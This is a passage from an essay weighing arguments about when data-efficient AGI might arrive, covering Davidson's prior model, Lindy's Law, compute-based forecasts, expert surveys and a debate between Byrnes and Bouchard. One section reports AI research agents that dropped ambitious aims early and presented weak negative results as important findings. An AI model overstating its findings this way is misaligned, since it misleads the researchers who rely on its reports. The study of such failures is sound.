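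The marks are better evidence of whether a technique is possible than of when someone will find it. They separate perpetual motion from the other goals, but they don't predict the order in which the others are achieved. Fusion power had an existence proof and decades of effort behind it, yet the nuclear chain reaction, which had neither, came much sooner.

There is strong support for the view that data-efficient AGI is possible. The brain is a better existence proof for it than the sun is for fusion power, because the brain is a convenient size and runs on about 20 watts. The brain also has the full set of abilities required, whereas birds, the existence proof for aircraft, carried only their own weight. Its main weaknesses as an example are that it is made of living cells and that evolution shaped it in advance. So far, no argument that a machine could not have the same abilities has succeeded.

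The claim that people will eventually find the technique is fairly well supported. They have strong incentives to find it, several groups are looking, and neuroscientists can study working brains, as aircraft designers studied birds. The claim holds only if civilization remains able to do the research and the method is simple enough for people to find. Byrnes thinks the method is fairly simple, but if much of human data efficiency depends on intricate priors from evolution, the search could take a very long time.

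Researchers disagree about what is missing, so it is harder to say how much the partial successes add to the argument. Knoche lists components such as planning inside a learned model, so he can treat results from Dreamer 4 and EfficientZero V2 as steps towards the goal. Byrnes thinks the central algorithm is undiscovered, so in his view improving LLMs may not lead to the goal. His appeal has a clear test of success, which is learning to drive after 30 hours of lessons, but it doesn't yet identify a missing part as precisely as Szilard's did.

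An appeal of this kind cannot support a date without evidence about the speed of discovery. Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years can at least be tested, since a failure to find the method by 2050 would count against it. A claim that someone will find the method some day gives no date, so it cannot be tested this way and gives no reason to expect the discovery in a particular decade.

Other findings could count against the appeal much sooner. Neuroscientists might work out how the cortex learns and find that its method, run on a computer, is no more data-efficient than gradient descent. That would remove much of Byrnes's reason for expecting a better algorithm. They might also find that the cortex depends on detailed inherited wiring that differs between regions, which would make his single, simple algorithm unlikely.

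Bouchard's opponent in the exchange about RL also proposed a test. The sceptics would be vindicated if systems trained by RL made no substantial gains within 18 to 24 months, despite continued investment. This is a fair test of whether progress continues, but a weak test of data efficiency, because developers could produce the gains by giving the systems more practice.

Even if someone is likely to discover the technique, the first machine to use it may need far more resources than the brain. The first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction took place in a pile of graphite and uranium that weighed hundreds of tonnes and produced about half a watt. Similarly, the first data-efficient AGI could need a data centre, and a version that runs on a gaming card might come later or never.

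## How likely an advance is when nobody knows what it will be

Popper and Deutsch doubted that anyone could predict when discoveries will come. Other writers have looked for evidence in the number of failed attempts so far, the dates of past breakthroughs, the growth of computing power and the opinions of experts.

### Treating each year as an attempt

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks how likely AGI should seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much work was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

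His model treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule works as if someone had already seen two trials, one success and one failure, before the real ones began. Applied to AGI, it gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 per cent within ten years. Davidson considers this far too high for an ambitious project, so he replaces the two imaginary trials with a larger number, *N*, of which one succeeded. The chance in the first year is then 1/*N*. After *n* years of real failure, the chance for the next year is:

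1/(*N* + *n*)

Suppose the first-year chance was 1 in 300. By 2026 there had been 70 failed years, so the chance for the next year is 1 in 370. The chance of failing ten more times in a row is:

(369/370) × (370/371) × … × (378/379) = 369/379

The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6 per cent. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, it is 10/179, or about 5.6 per cent.

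Seventy years of failure make little difference to someone who expected AGI to be hard and began with a chance of 1 in 300, which falls to 1 in 370. Someone who began with 1 in 10 would drop to 1 in 80. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't arrive soon. In his model, a very low forecast has to come mostly from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

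He estimates the first-year chance from four kinds of comparison. First, he lists 11 ambitious technologies and advances that scientific fields achieved, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for having picked successes, he gets a cautious figure of 1 in 300 and an optimistic one of 1 in 50. Second, mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures each year. This is his best data, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. Third, technologies that transform work and society are so rare that he thinks the chance should be below 1 in 130. Fourth, he checks that the same method wouldn't predict an implausible number of successes for other technologies under development, which suggests a limit of about 1 in 100. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure, and calls all four arguments fairly weak.

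### What counts as an attempt

A year in which 50 people work on a problem isn't the same as a year in which 50,000 do. Davidson therefore tries another kind of trial, a 1 per cent increase in the total work that AI researchers have done. He takes 4.3 per cent a year as normal growth for a research field and about 11 per cent as the figure for AI. A year of AI research then counts as about two and a half normal years:

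ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 ≈ 2.5

On this count, the 70 years since 1956 equal 174 normal years and the next ten equal 25. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI within ten years rises to about 5 per cent. The table shows the results of Davidson's method for the ten years from 2026. One column starts the count in 2000, roughly when he says computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable.

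| First-year chance | Years since 1956 | Years since 2000 | Research since 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 8.3% |

His third kind of trial is a 1 per cent increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. He expected chips to get cheaper and spending to rise, so many such trials would happen in a short time. His central estimates of the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 are 4 per cent when he counts years, 8 per cent when he counts research and 15 per cent when he counts computation. The last figure is high partly because he gives half the weight to a much later starting date. He combines the three with a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible and arrives at 8 per cent by 2036, but finds anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible.

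The choice of trial matters because it determines how much of the total effort is still to come. If AGI had looked easy at the start, the forecast would be close to the share of all trials that fall in the coming decade. The next ten years are 12.5 per cent of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036. But if AI research keeps growing by 11 per cent a year, about 65 per cent of all research done by 2036 will happen in those ten years. Someone who gave every year of a researcher's work the same chance of success could therefore defend a far higher forecast. Davidson prefers percentage increases because discoveries in most fields take more research over time. This assumption is reasonable, but nobody can check it for a discovery that hasn't happened.

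The number of trials is also hard to forecast. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the computation used for the largest system would double about 11 times between 2020 and 2036. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest system when he wrote, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, mostly during 2022, so six of the 11 doublings had happened within about two years.

Davidson points out that his method ignores how close present systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving, which some people consider the most important evidence. He thinks this makes his forecasts for the next few years too high. The method also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, though he found that a model with several successive steps gave similar forecasts beyond the first few decades. Because the method covers AGI by any route, its figures include the chance that known methods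 will be enough.

A forecaster needs other evidence to go much higher or lower. Byrnes thinks a new method will probably arrive within 25 years. When applied to years since 1956, Davidson's formula gives at most 26 per cent for the next 25 years, however easy AGI looked at first. So Byrnes's "probably" depends on his belief that the brain's algorithm is fairly simple and on his impression of current research.

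### If a better method existed, someone would have found it

A common objection to Byrnes (2025) is that a much more powerful method would be worth a fortune, so someone would already have found it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he concedes that very profitable technologies seldom go unnoticed for years and then suddenly appear, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the "torpedo" baseball bat that became popular in 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that was still unproved despite a $1 million prize, and the study of cause and effect in statistics, which remained confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

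The suitcase and the bat are weak examples because few people were trying to improve either, whereas companies now spend enormous sums on AI. Pearl's framework is a better example because many able people had worked on the problem. Byrnes's most useful example is the nuclear chain reaction. Nobody could have produced one before physicists understood the nucleus, and he suggests that a missing piece of understanding could be delaying the next AI method in the same way.

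In Davidson's model, the failure to find a method is strong evidence against the view that it is easy to find, but weak evidence against the view that it is hard. How strong the evidence is also depends on how thoroughly people have searched. Byrnes himself says that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns, which counts against a discovery in the next few years. But researchers have only recently been able to afford experiments on the scale of a human brain. One of Byrnes's readers estimated in 2025 that a human lifetime's worth of computation cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. If the right method shows its value only at that scale, the failures of earlier decades are weak evidence against finding it soon. The same reader thought this alone shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the chance of an advance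 in the next ten years above about 25 per cent.

Another reply to Byrnes is that somebody will probably have a weaker version of the method before anyone has the complete one, and developers could combine that version with LLMs and improve it gradually. If this is right, the lack of any impressive early version is evidence against a breakthrough within a year or two, but much weaker evidence against one within ten years.

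The research group AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends for sudden leaps and found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its previous course (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). For example, explosives had improved over about a thousand years from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

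High-temperature superconductors are closer to what Byrnes expects, since they were a large improvement in a field where specialists had already searched for decades. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Physicists had studied them since 1911, and took a theory from 1957 to mean that none could work at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and within two years related materials had raised the record to about 125 degrees.

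Such leaps are rare. The average trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of one in any year, or about 1 per cent in ten years. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, since the researchers picked many of the trends because they suspected leaps in them. Neither of the two AI trends they studied, in chess and image recognition, had a substantial leap. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in image recognition.

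But AlexNet also shows that a new paradigm can arrive without a leap. The 1 per cent figure is therefore evidence about the sudden change Byrnes expects, not about whether anyone will find a better method. Leaps were more common in particular features of products than in other measures. Developers have mostly treated data efficiency as a secondary feature, since they could buy or collect more data, so it may have more room for a leap than overall performance.

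Steady progress can also produce a sudden jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes improved for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. People who followed aviation had less reason to be surprised than those who followed ships. Byrnes similarly expects the next AI method to look like a minor research topic until shortly before it overtakes LLMs.

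### How large a departure is needed

In the May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that even people who think LLMs will never become AGI have little reason to expect decades of safety. He asks how different from LLMs the new paradigm would have to be. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are both well-known critics of LLMs, but LeCun thinks the first AGI could still use deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), and Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Alexander infers that the missing advance is probably about as large as the invention of LLMs or of deep learning.

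He then estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which assumes that a situation that has lasted for *a* years has an even chance of lasting another *a* years. The chance that it ends within *t* years is:

*t*/(*a* + *t*)

He dates the transformer and LLMs to 2017, nine years earlier. The formula gives an even chance of another advance that large within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the formula gives a one-in-four chance of an equally large advance within about five years. He points out that people who expect LLMs alone to become AGI often give similar dates.

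The table extends Alexander's method to larger departures. His list includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, but omits backpropagation, which became popular in 1986. Backpropagation calculates how each parameter in a layered network affects the error.

| An advance as large as | Date | Even chance within | One-in-four chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer and LLMs | 2017 | 9 years | 3 years |
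| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 years | 5 years |
| Backpropagation | 1986 | 40 years | 13 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 59 years | 20 years |

Moving the start of deep learning to 2012 would hardly change the result, but leaving out backpropagation would change it a lot. Companies such as Flapping Airplanes are considering a replacement for gradient descent, which depends on backpropagation in nearly all neural networks. Byrnes also expects a very different learning algorithm. Such an advance belongs in the third or fourth row, where the wait is much longer than Alexander suggests.

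He also chose his landmarks in hindsight, picking the steps that led to LLMs, so every one of them turned out to matter. A forecaster in 1985 might have listed expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, as the latest great advance. The next new paradigm could be as important as LLMs and still not provide what AGI requires, just as LLMs did not on the sceptics' view. If only one in three such paradigms provided it, a 25 per cent chance of a new paradigm would mean about an 8 per cent chance of the right one.

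Lindy's Law is also optimistic for a hard problem, because it is Davidson's formula with *N* set to 1, which makes no allowance for difficulty beyond the failures already observed. This is less of a fault in a forecast of a new paradigm than in a forecast of AGI, because researchers have found several new paradigms but have never built AGI. Alexander thinks the wait will be even shorter than the law predicts. He says that growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for discoveries getting harder, and that AI systems will soon contribute too.

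In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also argues that the best forecast simply extends the progress of LLMs. Companies have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out existing proposals, after which progress will continue at the old rate. This assumes that one of those proposals works, and companies would have little evidence of that if they had avoided testing them. Alexander's own list also has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. Slow computers explain part of that gap, but the next one could still last longer than a few months.

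### Forecasts based on computing power

Some forecasters estimate how much computation AGI would need and then ask when a developer could afford it. To allow for methods that nobody has invented, they usually assume that better algorithms will reduce the amount needed at a steady rate. "Effective compute" combines this algorithmic progress with growth in available computation, so halving the computation a task requires counts the same as doubling the computation available. A reader of Astral Codex Ten summarized one popular forecast as 1,000 to 10,000 times more effective compute for AI by the end of the decade, and therefore about as much improvement as in the previous three years.

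Davidson gives two estimates from biology that can serve as targets. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person's first 30 years take about 10²⁴ operations. His colleague Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best-known forecast of this type, puts all the computation in animals' nervous systems throughout evolution at about 10⁴¹ operations. GPT-4's training used about 20 times the lifetime figure and didn't produce AGI. This shows that a lifetime's worth of brain computation was not enough with the methods of 2022, but it doesn't refute the forecast, which gave only an even chance of AGI by that point.

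The evolution figure shows how the assumption about algorithms affects the date. It is 15.7 tenfold steps above what GPT-4 used. In Davidson's faster scenario, cheaper chips and higher spending provide about 0.4 of a tenfold step each year. The wait from 2022 would be:

15.7 / 0.4 ≈ 39 years

OpenAI found that over seven years, better algorithms had reduced the computation needed for a fixed score in image recognition by a factor of 44. That is about 0.235 of a tenfold step each year, which shortens the wait:

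15.7 / (0.4 + 0.235) ≈ 25 years

The second calculation includes unknown advances without identifying any. A breakthrough that cut the computation needed by a factor of 1,000 would count as about 13 years of ordinary algorithmic progress. But OpenAI measured how much computation networks needed for a task they could already do, so its figure is little evidence of how often researchers find a way to do something that no network could do before.

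In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to basing AGI forecasts on the brain's computation. He argued that engineers will use a different method from the brain's, and that how much computation they need depends on what they know. They might need far less than a brain uses if they understand enough, but even a vast amount might not help if they understand too little. He compared these forecasts to noticing that a brain runs on 20 watts and predicting AGI as soon as computers can draw 20 watts. He also pointed out that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010.

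This is a strong objection to treating either biological figure as the amount of computation AGI will need, but a weaker one to the claim that computation matters, since much of the progress in deep learning came from having more of it. Forecasts of this kind are most useful for existing methods that people can test at several sizes, and least useful for the method Byrnes expects, because he thinks it will need only a tiny fraction of the computation that LLMs use.

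### What experts expect

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people. Of those asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76 per cent said this was unlikely or very unlikely. This is good evidence of what researchers, who are experts on known methods, thought of those methods at the time. But the question specified no date and covered only current approaches. Someone who expected a new paradigm in 2030 could have given the same answer as someone who expected AGI in 2200.

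In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for dates. Their combined forecast gave machines a 10 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When the survey asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50 per cent until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart. The 50 per cent date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Differences this large suggest that few respondents had a settled view of the date.

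In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the expert answers imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

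Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Simon and Moravec expected human-level machines far too soon. More recently, forecasters have often underestimated the pace of progress. In a tournament that the same institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Errors in both directions are a reason to leave a wide range around a forecast and to avoid very small probabilities, but they don't justify moving the forecast either way.

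### Less than 1 in 1,000

Bouchard's forecast of less than 1 in 1,000 by the end of 2032 is well outside any such range. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard adds that the best guess might be below 1 in 10,000. An update in late November 2025 lowered the estimate to less than 1 in 5,000 and extended the period to the end of 2034.

One reason for such confidence is a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord about training LLMs by reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that another improvement as large as the step between successive GPT models would take a million times the total training computation used for xAI's Grok 4. That would mean building five new data centres for every chip in the original data centre, then using five years' worth of the world's electricity. If he is right, developers can't get far by doing much more of the same training, but a more efficient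 method could take them further.

Bouchard also observes that the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters fall after 2045, which makes the estimate look less extreme. But a median is a poor guide to the chance of an early arrival. The survey whose median was 2047 also gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027.

In the comments on Bouchard's essay, David Mathers, who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that its panel's median estimate of the chance of a "rapid scenario" by 2030 was 23 per cent. In that scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home. Mathers thought 23 per cent was much too high and put his own estimate at perhaps 2 or 3 per cent, but he argued that the panel's result should make Bouchard less certain. Bouchard answered that the scenario was less likely than discovering that President Kennedy was still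 alive.

Bouchard then told Mathers that the success of LLMs shouldn't have changed anyone's forecast. People should use the probability they would have given in 2018 if they had known there would be little progress over the next seven years. Davidson's method comes close to this, because it counts the years without AGI and ignores what LLMs can do. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 and 69 failed years by 2025, the chance for the next seven years is:

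7/375 ≈ 1.9%

This is almost 20 times Bouchard's upper limit. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent would require a first-year chance of about 1 in 6,900, but Davidson thinks anything below 1 in 3,000 is hard to justify.

Bouchard is entitled to go below 1.9 per cent, because Davidson admits that his method ignores how far present systems are from AGI. How far below depends on Bouchard's confidence in the evidence for that distance. Suppose that AGI by 2032 is impossible if Bouchard's arguments are sound, and has a 1.9 per cent chance if they aren't. Bouchard would then have to be about 95 per cent sure of the arguments to forecast 1 in 1,000, and about 99 per cent sure to make the updated forecast of 1 in 5,000.

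Arguments about undiscovered methods can't support that much confidence. Some of Bouchard's evidence has also weakened, since AI systems now score well on unfamiliar puzzles and games that they failed at in 2025. A forecast of about 1 per cent would be easier to defend and still be sceptical.

Bouchard also doubts that such numbers mean anything. This doubt has some basis, since nobody can repeat the years from 2025 to 2032 and count how often AGI arrives. Davidson says that his probabilities are reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances, and that only their first digit is meaningful. Still, a forecaster's probabilities can be tested across many predictions. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 separate events a chance of less than 1 in 1,000, no more than about one of them should happen. Nobody has such a record for new paradigms in AI, so there is no way to tell whether anyone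 can distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 50. This is a reason to distrust precise forecasts, especially extreme ones such as Bouchard's.

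## How fast a new technique could become a working system, and what preparation that justifies

After researchers find a new method, they still have to get it running, scale it up and turn it into a system that can do what people do. In October 2025 Bouchard and Byrnes debated Bouchard's claim that going from first idea to AGI is extremely unlikely to take as little as seven years. They went on to argue about whether people should prepare for a system that nobody can yet describe.

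### Seven years from idea to AGI

Byrnes asked Bouchard to imagine someone in 2018 predicting that a method found in only a paper or two would have 40,000 papers written about it and hundreds of billions of dollars invested in it by 2025. AI systems built with it would pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, although the best AI systems of 2018 could not pass a science test for 13-year-olds. LLMs did all of this, though almost anyone in 2018 would have called it extremely unlikely.

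Byrnes added that the next method could develop even faster. Its inventors would start with far more chips than the LLM pioneers had, better software for running one program on thousands of chips, and many people who know how to use both.

Another participant, titotal, replied that engineers have tuned these tools for present methods. Someone in 2020 could have pointed to all the work that had made Google searches fast and wrongly concluded that LLMs would be just as fast. Byrnes answered that some tools do carry over. For example, deep learning researchers found a use for software that programmers had built between 2010 and 2015 to store and process huge amounts of data in the cloud. Bouchard accepted this for general-purpose tools but doubted it for tools made specifically for deep learning. The advantage therefore depends on how different the new method is. A new kind of neural network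 could use nearly all the existing tools, but if the method didn't use gradient descent, little more than the chips and the general software might be useful.

Bouchard also pointed to the cost of experiments. He used one common estimate, that the brain does about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is roughly as many as each of the world's three fastest supercomputers. An AI company can build such a machine for a product, but few researchers could use one to test an unproven idea. Byrnes thinks a gaming graphics card would be enough, and Davidson's figure for the brain, 10¹⁵, is a thousand times lower than Bouchard's. These estimates differ so much that cost could be a serious obstacle or hardly an obstacle.

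Bouchard's main reply was that LLMs are not AGI, and Byrnes agrees. In 2025, most people who expected LLMs to become AGI thought it would take another two to seven years, or 9 to 14 years from the first proof of concept. Seven years of fast progress in LLMs also doesn't show that the same amount of progress would get a different method to AGI.

This is a good reply to anyone who uses LLMs to show that seven years is enough. But Byrnes claimed only that seven years is within the range of reasonable guesses. He suggested starting near even odds and said he would not have objected if Bouchard had written "below 20 per cent". Bouchard then explained that the figure of 1 in 1,000 was for AGI by any route, and that "extremely unlikely" had no number attached.

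### How long earlier ideas took

Both of them offered historical comparisons, and Bouchard added two estimates by researchers about their own programmes.

| Start | End | Years | Offered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT model, 2018 | Leading LLMs of 2025 | 7 | Byrnes |
| Just before AlexNet, 2012 | Leading LLMs of 2025 | 13 | Byrnes |
| Backpropagation, 1970 | AlexNet | About 41 | Bouchard |
| First mathematical model of a neural network, 1943 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats a Go champion, 2016 | 73 | Bouchard |
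| Yann LeCun's design for a machine that plans with a world model, 2022 | Human-level AI | At least 12 (LeCun's estimate) | Bouchard |
| Richard Sutton's Alberta Plan, 2022 | People "understand intelligence" | 8, with a 25% chance (Sutton's estimate) | Bouchard |

The starting dates are easy to dispute, and changing them can nearly close the gap between Bouchard's 41 years and Byrnes's seven. In 1970 a Finnish student published the calculation behind backpropagation, but he was not writing about neural networks, and researchers widely adopted it for them only after 1986. Counting from 1986, Bouchard's example took about 26 years. Researchers had trained a neural network to predict the next word by 2003, and counting from then, Byrnes's took 22.

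Even with agreed dates, a handful of cases could not establish that quick development is extremely unlikely. Suppose one new method in ten gets from idea to AGI within seven years. The chance that *n* methods picked at random all take longer is:

0.9ⁿ

Bouchard would need about 29 comparable cases, all of them slow, to reject a 10 per cent chance of a fast one at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

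One fast case is equally weak evidence for even odds. If only one method in ten develops that quickly, someone who can choose among seven methods still has a better-than-even chance of finding a fast one:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

None of the completed cases ended in AGI, so they only show how long easier goals took. They justify a wide range of guesses about AGI, and seven years is not a typical guess in that range, though it isn't absurd.

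The founders' estimates at least concern the right goal. LeCun said in 2024 that his programme would need "at least a decade and probably much more" to reach human-level AI. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, may have meant only that people would have a theory of intelligence by 2030, not a machine that used it. Founders tend to be optimistic about their own ideas, so LeCun's caution is decent evidence that his design won't succeed quickly, but much weaker evidence about a method someone else might propose. Bouchard treats both estimates more as goals than as forecasts, and notes that LeCun has told people to distrust anyone who promises AGI within ten years, including LeCun himself.

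### How much warning there would be

Byrnes objected to measuring the development time of LeCun's design from 2022. Someone deciding when to prepare needs to know how much time will be left once the danger is obvious, and three years after LeCun's paper, Bouchard saw no reason for urgency. If the design worked, most people would notice only when it did something LLMs could not. Byrnes guesses that AGI would then be no more than two years away.

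Byrnes is therefore describing a later and shorter stage than Bouchard. An idea could remain obscure for 40 years and then become AGI two years after its first impressive result. Byrnes also points out that researchers may have published the right idea ten or more years ago. If a method takes 20 years to develop and was proposed in 2012, it will be ready in 2032. So even if development takes far longer than seven years, AGI could still arrive by Bouchard's date.

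In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that going from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLM developers need millions of person-years. LLMs became useful quickly because they could imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did by playing. The hard part for AlphaZero was reaching the level of a skilled human player, and going far beyond it took little more than further training. Byrnes expects that any obstacle to superintelligence would also have kept the system from doing impressive work earlier. If developers did get stuck, they could consult the vast literature on the details of the brain, which would be much easier to use once someone understood the brain in outline.

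AlphaZero is a favourable example, because chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games. When a system is learning to run a company, it might take years for the results to show whether a decision was good. One of Byrnes's critics also expects the first working versions to be wasteful and to run on very large machines. On this view, somebody would use such a machine to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. That would give more warning, though perhaps not much more.

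A sceptic told Byrnes that scientists would surely see partial versions of AGI at their conferences long before it replaced them. Byrnes replied that someone in 2000 could have made the same argument about AI that gets superhuman scores on professional exams. That person would have expected AI to pass school science tests ten years before such a system appeared. AI was getting such scores by 2025, but in 2015 language software was still very poor and LLMs did not exist.

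The example shows that a lack of impressive results is poor evidence that AGI is at least ten years away. But it doesn't support a warning time as short as two years. GPT-3 attracted wide attention in 2020, and Byrnes and Bouchard agree that LLMs had still not become AGI five years later. Byrnes can answer that a brain-like system would develop differently, but he has no example of one.

### Whether present AI could find the missing method

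AI systems that could do research themselves might shorten both the search for a method and its development. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this prospect as an explicit premise of the leading AI companies. Anthropic published the post "When AI Builds Itself" in June 2026. In July OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but OpenAI's 81-page system card, a report on abilities and risks, doesn't mention this.

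Training another model is a familiar task with a clear goal, but inventing a new approach also requires choosing a question, deciding what evidence would answer it and recognizing when an idea has failed. Kirgis and colleagues tested these abilities. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credit for experiments. It also had full access to the web, but it could not look up the answers because the papers were not yet public. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

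The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas close to those of the human researchers. They tested these ideas on small datasets, some of them artificial, then dismissed them and presented the weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents mostly added caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

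A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, had nearly all the same faults. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they might have preferred their own approach. Both models had successors within months. The results are good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 were much better at engineering than at research judgement, but we can't tell from them how long this will last.

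Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts at research tasks scored by a fixed measure, such as training a small language model faster. Improving data efficiency is partly such a task. An agent could try thousands of changes to a training program and keep those that give a lower loss from the same 100 million tokens. This might well improve known methods, but a search that keeps only immediate gains would discard a new approach that starts out worse than the old one. Byrnes compares research on such approaches to inventing rocket parts, which don't make an aeroplane fly any better.

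Economists have asked whether AI's help with research could speed itself up, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, published a warning by two of these economists that people use the term with very different definitions. Their paper with seven colleagues avoids some of the confusion by setting out each feedback loop separately. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe each link in a loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities:

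strength = *e*₁ × *e*₂ × … × *e*ₙ

Suppose that making AI 10 per cent better raises research output by 5 per cent, and that 5 per cent more output makes AI another 6 per cent better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 1.2, so the strength is 0.6. The next gain is 3.6 per cent, and the gains shrink until they add up to about 25 per cent:

10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25

If the strength of this simple loop were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the real loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger. They also allow for the possibility that AI improves at research benchmarks without improving at wider economic work. Agents that optimize fixed scores but can't answer open questions would be an example.

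*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger assumption and gets a more dramatic result. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. The two papers are compatible because this one assumes that software research has already been automated, while the other estimates how strong the feedback is now. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were far from able to automate that research. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear, because adding more agents to a problem produces more repetition and waste.

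Byrnes expects LLMs to help find the next method only in the way that earlier research tools, such as Google or programming libraries, have helped. Evidence from 2026 suggests that they can do more once someone has specified the work. AI is therefore more likely to speed up the development of a promising idea than to help us find one sooner. This makes seven years from idea to AGI somewhat more plausible, but gives less reason to expect the idea itself soon.

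### Pascal's wager and its reversal

Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists, because any chance of infinite happiness outweighs a finite loss. Bouchard thinks the argument that people should do safety research because nobody can rule out AGI has the same weakness. If a bare possibility were reason enough to act, people would also have to obey any religion that threatens them with hell. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, because they can track asteroids and know that some have hit before. Bouchard thinks the chance that LLMs will become AGI is more like the chance that a particle accelerator will create a black hole, which is above zero only because scientists might be wrong about something basic.

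Byrnes agrees that Pascal's wager is a bad argument, but says many people make the opposite and worse mistake of ignoring a danger because it might not happen. He compares them to someone who leaves a heater next to the curtains because there is no guarantee of a fire. A 10 per cent or even a 1 per cent chance can justify precautions, and sometimes a smaller chance can too. For example, governments work to stop terrorists from getting nuclear weapons without knowing that any terrorist has a realistic chance of getting one.

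The two arguments concern different risks. Bouchard's comparison was with LLMs becoming AGI, which Byrnes doesn't expect either. Byrnes is worried about a new method, which he thinks will probably arrive within 25 years, so his case doesn't depend on a tiny probability. If nobody can estimate the probability of a new method, as Bouchard would reply, then nobody has grounds for treating it as negligible.

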